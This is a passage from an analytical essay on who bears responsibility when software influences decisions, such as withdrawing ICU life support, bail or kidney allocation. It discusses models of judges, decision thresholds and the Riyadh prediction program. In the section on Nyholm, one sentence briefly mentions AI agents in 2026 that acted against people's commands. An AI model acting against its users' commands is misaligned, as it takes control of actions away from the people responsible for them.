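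Part of the result may not have been anyone's decision. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders matched almost perfectly, because both depend heavily on how far a bullet penetrates. Counting both therefore gave harm, in effect, about twice the weight of stopping effectiveness. In Dawes's account nobody argues for this ratio, though it may have been sensible. It arose because the policymakers listed the two harms as separate measures, the ratings for them were nearly identical, and the compromise was supposed to favour no measure over another.

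The council's decision was also about policy. If a Denver officer later shot a man, the choice of bullet may have affected whether the man survived, but the officer decided to shoot. Nobody would say that Hammond and Adelman made that decision when they chose the weights. An automatic order to withdraw treatment is different because nobody has the officer's role. But if Denver had replaced its officers with machines that fired by themselves, that would not have made Hammond and Adelman the ones who decided whom to shoot.

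### Many hands

Who did what in Denver is fairly clear, but with most software this is much harder to establish, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person, because no one's failings would necessarily have been fatal without the others'.

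An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Helen Nissenbaum's account of accountability in computing. People usually blame someone who was both at fault and the cause of the harm. In computing, the person at fault is typically a programmer or designer, but the person who causes the harm is typically a user. Programmers also reuse code, sometimes in applications that its original writers had nothing to do with. So a hospital's software may have dozens of designers who have never met.

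The people behind the Therac-25 did not jointly decide to give anyone an overdose, although several were probably at fault for separate mistakes. A committee can decide something that none of its members would have chosen alone, but it has a procedure, such as a vote, for turning their views into a decision. The people behind the Therac-25 had no procedure for deciding to give an overdose, and none of them wanted to give one.

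### Results that designers cannot foresee

So far the designers could have known what their software would do, but *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that this is no longer true of machines that learn. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. If the machine learns as it operates, Matthias says, neither can predict its behaviour, even in principle, so neither can be morally responsible or liable for it. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in which no one can be held responsible for what they do.

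Many intensive-care models do not keep learning once they are in use. After the Bahir Dar researchers fitted their formula, its weights stayed fixed, and anyone with a pocket calculator can work out its result for any patient. The researchers could not know which patients it would be used on, but they could know a good deal about how it would score them. Suppose a hospital automatically withdraws treatment from 1,000 patients, each with a 90 percent predicted risk of death. If the predictions are accurate, about 100 of those patients would have lived with continued treatment. Whoever sets the threshold can foresee roughly how many such deaths there will be, but not which patients would have lived. Matthias's gap is a more serious worry for a system that keeps learning on the ward, because even its error rate may change after its designers have tested it.

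The delegation claim gains no support whether Matthias is right or wrong about learning machines. If he is right, a machine's designers could not have known what they were supposedly deciding. If he is wrong, they may be responsible for what they could foresee, but foreseeing that people will die does not amount to deciding each person's case.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replies to worries like Matthias's, mainly as raised by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks nobody can fairly be held responsible for a killing by an autonomous weapon. Sparrow argues that the programmers cannot control or predict the weapon, the officers' orders do not fully determine what it does, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Nyholm points out that unpredictability alone excuses nobody. A person who chooses to use a dangerous device, knowing that it works at random, is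 responsible for the harm it does. This seems right, and it also shows that someone can be responsible for an outcome without having decided it. A hospital that let a random number generator choose which patients to take off ventilators would be responsible for every death, even though nobody had decided who would die.

Nyholm himself treats the machine as a junior partner. In one of his examples, an adult and a child rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea, and the adult supervises and would take over if necessary. Most people would hold the adult responsible. Nyholm thinks self-driving cars and military robots are in the child's position, since people set the machines' goals, watch how they perform, and can stop or change them.

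Nyholm suggests finding the responsible people by asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. The answers vary even between similar machines. In 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and Google accepted "some responsibility". Later that year a Tesla on autopilot crashed and killed the man inside, and Tesla said that the customer is always in control and responsible. Nyholm can make sense of both responses, because Google's engineers were monitoring and updating their own test car, while Tesla expected the driver to supervise. But Tesla had an obvious interest in holding the driver responsible, and a driver who rarely needs to step in may find it hard to keep paying attention.

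For the woman on the ventilator, the answer to most of Nyholm's questions is the hospital. Its managers chose to connect the formula to her treatment, they can disconnect it, and their staff can see what it does. The designers probably understand the formula better. They would matter much more if they also monitored its results and adjusted the weights every month. So who decides depends heavily on what people do after the design is finished, which the delegation claim leaves out.

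Nyholm's account depends on people actually supervising the machines. He accepts that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people lost control of a machine, though he thinks this is not usually the case with cars and current military robots. The AI agents that acted against people's commands in 2026 come closer to such a loss of control. But someone still chose to run them, and under Nyholm's point about random devices, not knowing what the agents would do would not be enough to excuse that person.

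### Which kinds of responsibility a computer can bear

A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA, states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. The slide's writer was worried about who would answer for such a decision, and seems to have thought that a computer could make one, since otherwise there would be little point in forbidding it.

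In *Computers in control*, Kuflik (1999) distinguishes six senses of "responsible", and a computer can be responsible in some of them. It can be causally responsible for a death, as a storm can be for a flood. It can be functionally responsible for a job within a larger system, as a ventilator is for moving air. Role responsibility consists of the duties that go with a position. A hospital can give software the tasks of a position, such as checking every patient's risk each morning, but it is less clear that software can have a duty to do them.

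Moral accountability means having to answer to others for one's actions. Software can print out reasons, as MYCIN did, but the software that hospitals use cannot accept blame or make amends. We also praise conscientious people as "responsible", but it would be odd to praise the Bahir Dar formula in this way. *From coder to creator* (Matthias 2009) proposes criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility that learning machines might bear. Such criteria could help courts, but they would not give the woman's children anyone to argue with.

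The remaining sense is oversight responsibility, the duty to check that something is still doing its job properly and to take the job away if it isn't. One program can monitor another, but then somebody has to oversee the monitor. Kuflik thinks that people can reasonably defer to human or machine expertise, much as patients defer to doctors. They don't have to review every result, but they must review the system at least periodically and be prepared to revoke its authority. He also warns that people who lose touch with the experience behind a program's design will become even more fallible.

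These distinctions help explain why the delegation claim can seem obvious. Designers are causally responsible for a great deal, and they are accountable for choosing poor data or ignoring a known error. It is easy to conclude from this that they are responsible for everything, and then that they decided everything. But if a hospital in London copies a formula from a research team in Bahir Dar, only the hospital can oversee how the formula is used there.

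Some philosophers now deny that there is a gap and argue that too many people are usually responsible for harm caused by AI. By 2025, researchers were also mapping who is responsible for an AI system, in which sense, and for which part of what happened. Under this approach, the designers might answer for a badly fitted weight, the managers for connecting the formula to the ventilator, and a doctor for entering the wrong coma score. None of them would be less responsible because the others were responsible too.

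Trystan Goetze, who wrote the Blog of the APA article, is less confident that anyone can divide up the blame. The people involved may have lacked control over the result or been unable to predict it, and in a large organisation each person may have contributed very little. Goetze instead asks developers and deployers to take responsibility, as parents do when their child breaks a neighbour's window. The parents did not break it and may have been unable to prevent it, but they apologise, explain and put things right. Both the company and the hospital would owe the woman's children an explanation, whoever was to blame. If neither could explain why the software had stopped her treatment, they should replace the software.

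## Models that copy human judges

If a model of judges determines what happens to the woman on the ventilator, the judges it copies may have decided her case, with the designer only passing on their view. That depends on what the judges contribute to the model and what the designer does.

### Building the model

BAIT (Behavioral Artificial Intelligence Technology) is a Dutch method for building models of judges, adapted from a technique that economists developed to predict consumers' choices. As ten Broeke and colleagues describe it, two to four experts first define the decision and list the factors that probably affect it. They set a range for each factor and exclude combinations that would hardly ever occur. The designers then choose the form of the model, for example whether each extra year of age counts equally or counts more in older patients. Next they write hypothetical cases, combining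 the factors so that each answer gives as much information as possible about how much each factor counts. A larger group of experts then says what it would do in each case.

When there are two options, the model adds up the weighted factors to get a total, V, and converts V into a probability:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−V))

P is the share of judges the model predicts would choose the option. V is the logarithm of the odds, so this is the formula for predicting deaths in intensive care, rearranged and applied to doctors' choices. When V is 0, P is one half.

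To find the weights, a computer starts with provisional ones and calculates how probable they make the experts' actual choices. It then adjusts the weights until it cannot make those choices any more probable. Suppose four doctors judge one case and three of them choose to continue treatment. If P for that case is 0.75, the probability of getting those answers is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.105. A P of 0.5 would give 0.063 and a P of 0.9 would give 0.073, so 0.75 fits best. With many cases, the computer looks for the single set of weights that makes all the experts' choices, taken together, most probable.

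Here is an invented example. A hospital's panel of doctors judges a series of cases, and their choices yield a V for continuing treatment that starts at 2.0. It falls by 0.5 for each decade of age over 60 and by 0.8 if the patient is frail, and it rises by 0.9 if the patient wants treatment. For a frail 80-year-old who wants treatment:

V = 2.0 − (2 × 0.5) − 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.1

P = 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)) ≈ 0.75

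The model predicts that three-quarters of the panel would continue. Suppose a second panel agrees with the first about everything except frailty, which it weighs at −2.0. V becomes −0.1 and P becomes 0.475. If the hospital's threshold is one half, the first panel's model recommends continuing and the second panel's model recommends withdrawal for the same patient. This can happen without either panel being wrong about the facts, because they could agree on how long she is likely to live and in what condition but disagree about how much her frailty should count.

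### What the Dutch studies measured

Ten Broeke and colleagues' experiment was about necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease. Babies who need surgery die without it, but up to half die during or soon after the operation, and long-term problems are common. Two surgeons and two neonatologists chose 14 factors. Fifteen specialists then each chose between surgery and comfort care in 35 scenarios.

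The most influential factors were the length of the pregnancy, the results of a brain scan and the baby's birth weight. The parents' preference came fourth, and the baby's sex made no detectable difference. The published weights imply that if 18 percent of the specialists would recommend surgery for a baby whose parents preferred comfort care, about 65 percent would recommend it for the same baby if the parents wanted surgery.

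On average, the model's prediction was within 4.5 percentage points of the share of specialists who had recommended surgery. This is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, because it had 22 adjustable numbers and the researchers tested it on the same 35 scenarios they had used to fit it. They present the study only as an illustration of the technique. Three of the five researchers have ties to Councyl, the company that sells BAIT, and two of them co-founded it.

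The same three people also worked on the life-support study by Thoral and colleagues. Because that model has three options, continuing treatment and the trial week each have their own V, while withdrawal has a V of zero. The predicted share for each option is e raised to its V, divided by the sum of e raised to V for all three options.

Fewer than half of the 75 doctors whom the researchers invited completed the experiment. The model's fit was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is no better than treating the three options as equally likely and 1 is perfect prediction. Thoral and colleagues call this fit good, and it is by the conventions for this measure. But the model still leaves much of what the doctors did unexplained. The published figures imply that it typically gave a probability of about 45 percent to the option a doctor had chosen, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

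Still, the experiment revealed some things that the doctors might not have reported about themselves. In the planning sessions, they had suggested that a patient's expected length of stay would influence the decision, but it had no detectable effect in the experiment. Real groups of doctors also differed, as the invented panels did. Ten of the participants were fellows, doctors still training in intensive care. Frailty had a weight of −3.08 against continuing in their choices, compared with −0.70 in those of the fully qualified intensivists. The fellows' weights were larger for most factors, which can happen when a group answers more consistently, but the difference was statistically significant only for frailty.

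Neither study tested whether doctors decide better with the model than without it, or compared its results with decisions about real patients. The life-support cases did not specify a disease and showed each patient at a single moment, whereas doctors on a ward reassess a patient over days. The cases also left out influences such as staffing, a shortage of beds, religious belief and a doctor's experience of being sued. Thoral and colleagues add that the model cannot show why the doctors thought a factor was relevant.

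### Why a copy can beat the original

Some models of judges predict better than the judges they copy, even though everything in the models came from those judges. In a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinical psychologists used the results of a personality test to predict whether patients would later receive a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's predictions. Dawes reports that 26 of the 29 models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they were fitted to. In another study, 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, and the models predicted more accurately than all 80.

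Dawes first explained why a model can outperform the judge it copies by saying that judges apply good principles inconsistently. Someone choosing among applicants for graduate school may weigh their test scores and past grades sensibly, but she also gets tired, has headaches, and rates a mediocre applicant higher after seeing three poor ones. A model fitted to her choices keeps the weights she gives to scores and grades but leaves out these other influences.

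Dawes wrote "I was wrong" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). He had asked an assistant to build models with random weights, requiring only that each factor count in the right direction. They built 10,000 such models for each set of data. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
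|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Scores that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better than both. So the models probably beat the judges because almost any sensible weighted sum predicts well when the direction of each factor's effect is known, not because they had copied the judges' sense of how much each factor matters. In Dawes's view, people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it. He cites a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity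 did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the features they had noted in the biopsies did.

Dawes knew of one published exception, in which the judges did better than models of them. Forty-three bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74 percent of the time on average, against 72 percent for their models. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some very lopsided financial figures, and most of the models then beat their officers. But the ratio of each firm's assets to its liabilities predicted the outcome correctly 80 percent of the time, more often than the average officer or the average model.

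These comparisons give the judge and the formula the same coded facts. Dawes acknowledged that a clinician may also know things that nobody has coded, and that the studies do not cover such knowledge. The woman's doctors can see her face and talk to her children, so they may have an advantage that the psychologists working from test results lacked, though they may not use it well.

### Bail in Harris County

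*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After each hearing, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond or set a bond that required money. The researchers fitted a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and previous warrants, to each magistrate's record. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 percent of the decisions.

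However, the researchers had first removed about 18 percent of the cases because none of the good simple trees they found for the magistrate could predict them. Removing cases that the trees get wrong makes the trees look more accurate. A tree that matches 85 percent of the remaining decisions matches only about 70 percent of the full set.

Manchanda and colleagues defend the cut by saying these cases reflect faulty or missing data. They read the records of 100 of them and found forms with the wrong boxes ticked, charges in other counties, and details the magistrate knew but the database lacked. In one pair of cases, both defendants faced the same class of family assault charge. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby. The magistrate released only the first on a personal bond. Someone trying to find the magistrate's rule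 would treat this difference as noise, but for the second man's wife it was probably the most important thing the magistrate did that day.

The magistrates also differed from one another. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result about 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. Unrecorded details like those in the assault cases may explain some of the disagreement, but the magistrates' trees also differed. The trees for one pair of magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. Anyone who wants a model to copy the judges in Harris County therefore has to choose which ones to copy.

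### When there is no outcome to score against

Goldberg and Dawes could say that a model beat a judge because they had an outcome to score both against. Bail decisions also have an outcome, whether a released defendant returns to court, but Manchanda and colleagues did not use it. They cite Kleinberg and colleagues' study of New York bail decisions, which fitted a model to what defendants did after release. The study suggested that judges could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. A model fitted to the judges' choices could not have shown this, because it would have treated those choices as the right answers.

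It is much harder to define the outcome when doctors decide whether to withdraw life support. Survival is not an adequate measure, because the doctors are also deciding whether survival in a certain condition is worth what the woman would go through to get it. If 63 percent of intensivists would continue her treatment and her own doctor would not, later events may not show who was right.

Dawes thought formulas could help even where nobody can measure the outcome. In his example, universities cannot measure an applicant's long-term professional fulfilment, but they can be fairly sure that intelligence and past achievement help predict it. This is a measurement problem, since there is presumably a fact about how an applicant's career turns out. In the ventilator case, people can agree on every fact about what would happen and still disagree about what to do.

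The finding about random weights is also less reassuring here than it is for grades. Dawes points out that formulas with quite different weights can still give similar results. If two uncorrelated factors X and Y are on the same scale, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, which is close enough for most predictions. But if the factors follow a bell curve and the threshold is at the average, the two formulas still give opposite recommendations in about one case in five. When the outcome is known, someone can check which formula does better in those cases. In a moral choice there may be no outcome to check, so the frail 80-year-old's treatment depends on which panel the hospital asked.

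Even when there is no outcome to check decisions against, a model of judges can be more consistent than they are. This has some value, since it seems unfair for a patient's life to depend on whether her doctor slept badly. But consistency doesn't make decisions right, since a model that always gave too much weight to age would also be perfectly consistent.

Dawes also concluded from his random models that linear models are "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit almost anything. A model's weights therefore may not describe how doctors think. The weights from the Dutch experiments are more informative than those from ordinary records, because the designers varied the factors independently as far as they could. But they still only summarize the doctors' choices, and doctors could have reached the same choices by reasoning in quite different ways.

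### Does the panel decide?

The designer of a model that copies judges has less control over the weights than someone who writes a rule. Suppose the designer in the invented example thinks frailty should count for little, but the second panel's choices imply a weight of −2.0. The designer has to accept that weight or tamper with the data. To that extent, the delegation claim is weaker for these models than for a formula whose weights the designer picks.

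The designers of a model choose the panel of people it copies. Thoral and colleagues note that in similar experiments members of the general public chose withdrawing treatment more often than doctors and nurses did, so a panel of ordinary people might have produced a different model. The designers also choose which factors the panel sees and how the model combines them. Thoral and colleagues found signs that the effect of age differed from one step in age to the next, but they kept a constant weight because it was simpler and easier to interpret. Intensivists from the two hospitals helped to choose the factors, so some of the designers belonged to the profession they were modelling.

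The panel does not decide the woman's case either, since none of the 36 doctors considered her. They took part in a research project and did not agree to set policy for other doctors' patients. The model's policy may also be one that none of them holds. If half of a panel would always continue treatment for a certain kind of patient and the other half would always withdraw it, the model predicts 50 percent for each choice, although nobody on the panel is undecided.

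### Kidneys at three in the morning

A more ambitious proposal is to build a model that copies people's moral judgements and then corrects them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) begin *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* with a transplant surgeon who told them about a call at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others.

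Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to survey doctors, hospital administrators and the public about what should and should not influence who gets a kidney. The researchers would edit the answers into a clear list, add features that ethicists consider relevant, and check the list with new participants. They would then present pairs of patients whose features conflict, such as one who is younger and one who has waited longer, and ask who should get the kidney. Participants could also choose to flip a coin, and those choices would show which differences they consider too small to matter. A computer would then fit a model to each person's choices.

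In preliminary surveys, almost everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count, and the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. Respondents were divided over criminal records and over whether people with children or elderly dependants should have priority. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg warn that giving each factor a simple weight may not be enough. Having five children may count in a patient's favour, for instance, but perhaps not if the patient has a conviction for child abuse.

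Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg then want to predict what people would choose if they were better informed, less confused and less biased. To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers could give some participants more information and see whether their choices change. To look for confusion, they could describe each patient by three features, then six, then nine. To look for bias, they could hide a patient's race, and also compare the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike, in case another feature, such as a postcode, is a proxy for race. The surgeon could consult a model of his corrected judgements. If its prediction differed from his decision, he would have a reason to think again, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg insist that "the doctor still has to decide".

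What the surgeon would say when rested and well informed could partly supply the missing outcome. The outcome in Goldberg's study was also a judgement, a diagnosis that someone made later with fuller information. Researchers could test some of the predictions by informing people and asking them again. This would not prove that the informed answer is morally right, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that the answer is evidence of what is right.

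The corrections also give the designers their greatest influence. Suppose a participant gives weight to a patient's dependants only when she can see many other features. She may be confused, or she may think that dependants matter only in certain circumstances. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it may be hard to tell which, but somebody has to decide before the model can correct her. Correction may remove mistakes that the model would otherwise copy from the judges, but the more the designers correct, the more the result depends on what they count as a mistake, and the better the delegation claim fits.

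### Does copying freeze past judgement?

Another objection is that a model of judges keeps applying the moral views of the people it copied after other people's views have changed. Vierhout (2024), in *The Possibility of Normative Moral Decision Making Artificial Intelligence*, raises this objection against BAIT. She argues that moral decision making may become conservative if professionals treat BAIT's results as instructions, and more so if they also use those results to justify their decisions. She adds that people who rely on BAIT leave out motives that are important but hard to identify.

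A model fitted to the decisions of the Dutch student-grant officials, who might give a girl less because she could sew her own clothes, would have included a weight against girls. It would have fitted the data well, and better data of the same kind would only have made the weight more precise. Even if the officials had later become ashamed of the practice, the model would have kept reducing girls' grants until somebody changed it.

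Something similar could happen in intensive care. Thoral and colleagues expected frailty to strongly influence the doctors' choices, because clinicians have begun to use it alongside age to judge risk, but age still influenced them more. If doctors come to rely less on age, a model fitted to choices from 2023 and 2024 will still give it the old weight. The model also can't take account of a new moral argument about something outside its twelve factors.

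Defenders can reply that written guidelines also go out of date, and that people can hold a prejudice for forty years without a model. Published weights are at least visible, and an official who saw that his agency's decisions implied a penalty for girls might have objected sooner than one who considered each applicant separately. In Harris County, the researchers found that race helped to predict some magistrates' decisions but not others', which nobody could have learned by reading a single file. This is a good argument for using models of judges to examine past decisions, but a much weaker one for letting them make new ones.

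Designers can also refit a model with each new real decision, as Ten Broeke and colleagues suggest, so that it can follow changes in medical opinion. They also warn that a panel's misjudgements could carry over into real decisions if the model's output unduly influences doctors. If doctors have seen the model's percentages before they choose, their choices partly reflect the old panel's views, and a model refitted to those choices will make the old views look more popular than they are. Refitting the model to the choices of doctors who had never used it would be better, but such doctors would be harder to find as more hospitals adopted it.

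## From a predicted risk of death to a decision to stop treatment

The designers of an outcome model fit it to what happened to patients, so they don't have to choose which judges to copy. But if the model estimates the woman's risk of death at 92 percent, her doctors still have to judge whether that is high enough to stop her treatment. The answer depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, so more records would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't settle the question.

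### Where a threshold comes from

The doctors could make the mistake of stopping treatment when she would have survived with it, or of continuing when she is going to die anyway. Let A be the harm from wrongly stopping, which is mainly the loss of her life. Let B be the harm from wrongly continuing, which includes more days of suffering for her and more distress for her children. Let p be the probability that she will die even if treatment continues.

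If the doctors stop, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)A. If they continue, they are wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is pB. Stopping is better when

(1 − p)A < pB

Adding pA to both sides gives A < p(A + B), so the doctors should stop when

p > A/(A + B)

If wrongly stopping treatment is 19 times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the threshold for stopping is a 95 percent risk of death (19/20). If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent. A hospital that stops treatment at 90 percent is treating wrongly stopping as nine times as bad as wrongly continuing, even if nobody there has thought about it that way. At a risk of 92 percent, a doctor who accepts a ratio of 9 to 1 would stop and a doctor who accepts 19 to 1 would continue, although they agree on every fact about the patient.

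Researchers have used very different thresholds. Teno, Murphy and colleagues (1994), in *Prognosis-based Futility Guidelines*, simulated a policy of refusing life support to patients with at most a 1 percent chance of surviving two months, which implies a ratio of 99 to 1. Relias Media's *Objectives are unreliable on life support withdrawal* describes a study that modelled withdrawal for patients with a predicted risk of death above 90 percent. Among patients right at the threshold, the second policy would lead to ten times as many deaths that treatment could have prevented.

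The formula doesn't specify who should choose the ratio. The woman has the best claim to choose it, since most of A and much of B fall on her. If she has told her children that she would rather die than live with severe disabilities, and survival would probably leave her with them, then A is much smaller than her doctors might assume. The formula also treats survival as a single outcome, so somebody has to work out what kind of survival is likely before setting A.

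Beil, Proft and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care*, argue that probabilities are meaningless for a single patient, and that for her there is no objective difference between a predicted mortality of 10 percent and one of 90 percent. This is hard to believe, because someone choosing between an operation that kills 10 percent of patients and one that kills 90 percent has an excellent reason to prefer the first, even though she will have only one operation. But Beil and colleagues are right that a probability cannot settle a dispute about what to do. They want the doctors and the patient, or whoever speaks for her, to agree on how to interpret it. They also suggest observing the patient for longer, which can make the prediction less uncertain.

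### The Riyadh Intensive Care Program

In the 1980s, doctors at the Riyadh Armed Forces Hospital in Saudi Arabia tried to predict deaths accurately enough to guide decisions about individual patients. They began with APACHE II, an American score that rates severity of illness from 0 to 71. It combines eleven measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, with the patient's coma score, age and chronic diseases.

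A single score taken on admission was not enough to justify stopping treatment. Jacobs, Chang and Lee (1987), in *One year's experience with the APACHE II severity of disease classification system*, followed 210 patients, 66 of whom died. The average predicted risk of death was 13.3 percent for the survivors and 47.2 percent for those who died. The difference is large, but doctors would not stop treatment because of a 47 percent risk.

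The same three doctors then scored patients every day and looked for trends. As Chang, Jacobs and Lee (1988), in *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis*, explain, they first raised the score to allow for failing organs:

organ failure score = APACHE II score × (1 + organ failure coefficient)

The coefficient depends on how many organ systems have failed and for how long, and is never more than 0.1. The program predicted death for anyone whose organ failure score on the first day was above 35. If the first score was between 31 and 35, the program waited a day, then predicted death unless the score had fallen by more than 2.5. On later days, it predicted death if the score had risen by more than 2.5 since the day before and was above 27. The doctors called these patients "leapers". "Creepers" were patients whose scores rose slowly until they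 passed 35.

Suppose two of the woman's organ systems have been failing for a week, and her APACHE II score has risen overnight from 23 to 26. The coefficient for two failing systems is 0.064 on the sixth day and 0.068 on the seventh, so her organ failure score rises from about 24.5 to 27.8. The program then predicts that she will die. If her APACHE II score had risen only to 25, her organ failure score would have been 26.7, and the program would have made no prediction.

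The program either predicted death or didn't, without reporting a probability. Its cut-offs implicitly set how high the risk had to be for it to predict death. Chang and colleagues studied 100 patients and chose cut-offs that would not predict death for any survivor, which meant missing more than half of the deaths in that group. They then tested the program on the next 210 patients. It predicted 37 of the 72 deaths and did not predict death for anyone who survived.

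That is impressive, but the program could still be wrong. By the statistical "rule of three", if something has not happened in n attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Chang and colleagues divided 3 by all 210 patients and put the long-term risk of a false prediction at 1.4 percent. But a family told that a patient will die needs to know how often predictions of death are wrong. The program had made only 37 of them, and 3 divided by 37 is about 8 percent. So the results were compatible with a risk of death as low as 92 percent among these patients, which would be too low for anyone who accepts a ratio of 19 to 1.

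Chang and colleagues also knew that the cut-offs might not work in other hospitals. None of their patients with a first-day APACHE II score above 35 had survived, but 16 percent of such patients in an American series had. The researchers recommended that each intensive-care unit spend at least a year checking the program on its own patients.

Doctors and nurses make false predictions of death too. In *Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients* (Chang, Lee and Jacobs, 1989), their false-positive rates ranged from 7.7 to 16.7 percent, while the program again made no false predictions. When the staff and the program both predicted death, they were always right, but they agreed on only a fifth of the deaths.

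### Why 99.8 percent is not the chance of dying

A larger test was less reassuring. Jacobs, Arnold and colleagues (1992), in *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis*, ran the program on the records of 1,155 patients, 209 of whom had died. It predicted 31 of the 209 deaths, a sensitivity of 14.8 percent. It made three false predictions of death, and its specificity, the share of survivors whose deaths it did not predict, was 99.8 percent.

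The specificity of 99.8 percent is the share of the 946 survivors for whom the program did not predict death, and most of them were probably never near the cut-offs. It is not the chance that a patient will die once the program has predicted it. That chance depends only on the patients with a prediction of death. If 31 of them died and three lived, it was 31 out of 34, or 91 percent.

The reported figures are slightly inconsistent, because three false predictions among 946 survivors would make the specificity 99.7 percent. A specificity of 99.8 percent corresponds to two false predictions, which would mean that 31 of the 33 patients predicted to die did so, or 94 percent. Either way, 6 to 9 percent of the patients predicted to die survived, far more than the 0.2 percent that a reader might wrongly infer from the specificity. With so few predictions, the true rate could easily be higher.

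At the same sensitivity and specificity, a larger share of the predictions of death are wrong where fewer patients die. Among 10,000 patients in units with a death rate of 5 percent, the program would correctly predict 74 of the 500 deaths and wrongly predict the deaths of 19 of the 9,500 survivors. About one in five of the patients predicted to die would live, although the specificity would still be 99.8 percent.

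The consultants had judged 115 of the 209 patients who died hopeless, nearly four times as many as the program had. Identifying more of the patients who would die is an advantage only if the doctors also judged few survivors hopeless. Jacobs, who had helped develop the program, and his new colleagues said they would be unhappy to recommend its general use without a careful explanation of its dangers.

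### The dispute at Guy's Hospital

On 24 August 1994, David Bihari, the director of intensive care at Guy's Hospital in London, said on BBC television that he would use the program to help choose which patients to stop treating. According to The Independent's *'Death by computer' proposition dismissed*, published the next day, he had to cut 3 to 7 percent from a £3.3 million budget. The computer displayed a coffin symbol for any patient unlikely to survive 90 days. Bihari said he would stop treatment for some patients, although research suggested the computer might be wrong in one case in 20.

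The trust that ran the hospital refused. Its spokesman said the computer was there only to audit the unit's performance, and that Bihari had no authority to use it in clinical decisions. He had not asked the ethics committee for permission either. The 1988 paper had proposed the program as an aid to decisions about continuing or withdrawing treatment, so the head of intensive care at another hospital was wrong to tell The Independent that it had been meant only for audits.

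Another expert knew of no published research behind Bihari's claim that the program was right 95 to 96 percent of the time, but *Outcome Prediction for the Individual Patient in the ICU* (Chang and Bihari, 1994) had apparently reported the figures in a German surgical journal a few months earlier. *Identification of Futility in Intensive-Care* (Atkinson, 1994), published in the Lancet that autumn, gave a slightly different count. The program had predicted that 137 of 3,600 patients would die, and 131 of them died within 90 days of leaving hospital. Two of the other six died later, and four were alive with a good quality of life.

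In *Computers do not decide to stop life support*, a letter dated 29 August, Bihari replied that doctors and families make these decisions, and that the program is one source of information alongside examinations, X-rays and blood tests. Richard Nicholson, the editor of the Bulletin of Medical Ethics, had already made a similar point to The Independent: "The computer doesn't switch off the ventilator, the doctor does." Bihari added that the trust had not told him to close the system down.

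Nicholson was right about Bihari's plan, and his remark also counts against the delegation claim, since the doctors in Riyadh could not switch off a ventilator in London. But the computer could still make a big difference. If a doctor switched off the ventilator whenever the coffin appeared, without considering anything else, the cut-offs from Riyadh would determine which of his patients died.

Bihari's strongest argument was about beds. He estimated that British intensive-care units refused perhaps one in four of the patients whom other doctors referred to them, and thought it made little sense to prolong hopeless treatment while people with reversible illnesses were turned away. This changes the threshold. A patient in a bed keeps somebody else out of it whether she lives or dies, so continuing her treatment has an extra cost, C, in either case. The doctors should then stop when

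p > (A − C)/(A + B)

If A is 19 and B is 1, the threshold is 0.95 when beds are plentiful (C = 0) and 0.90 when a shortage raises C to 1. A woman with a 92 percent risk of death would therefore keep her treatment when beds are plentiful but lose it during a shortage, even though her condition was the same.

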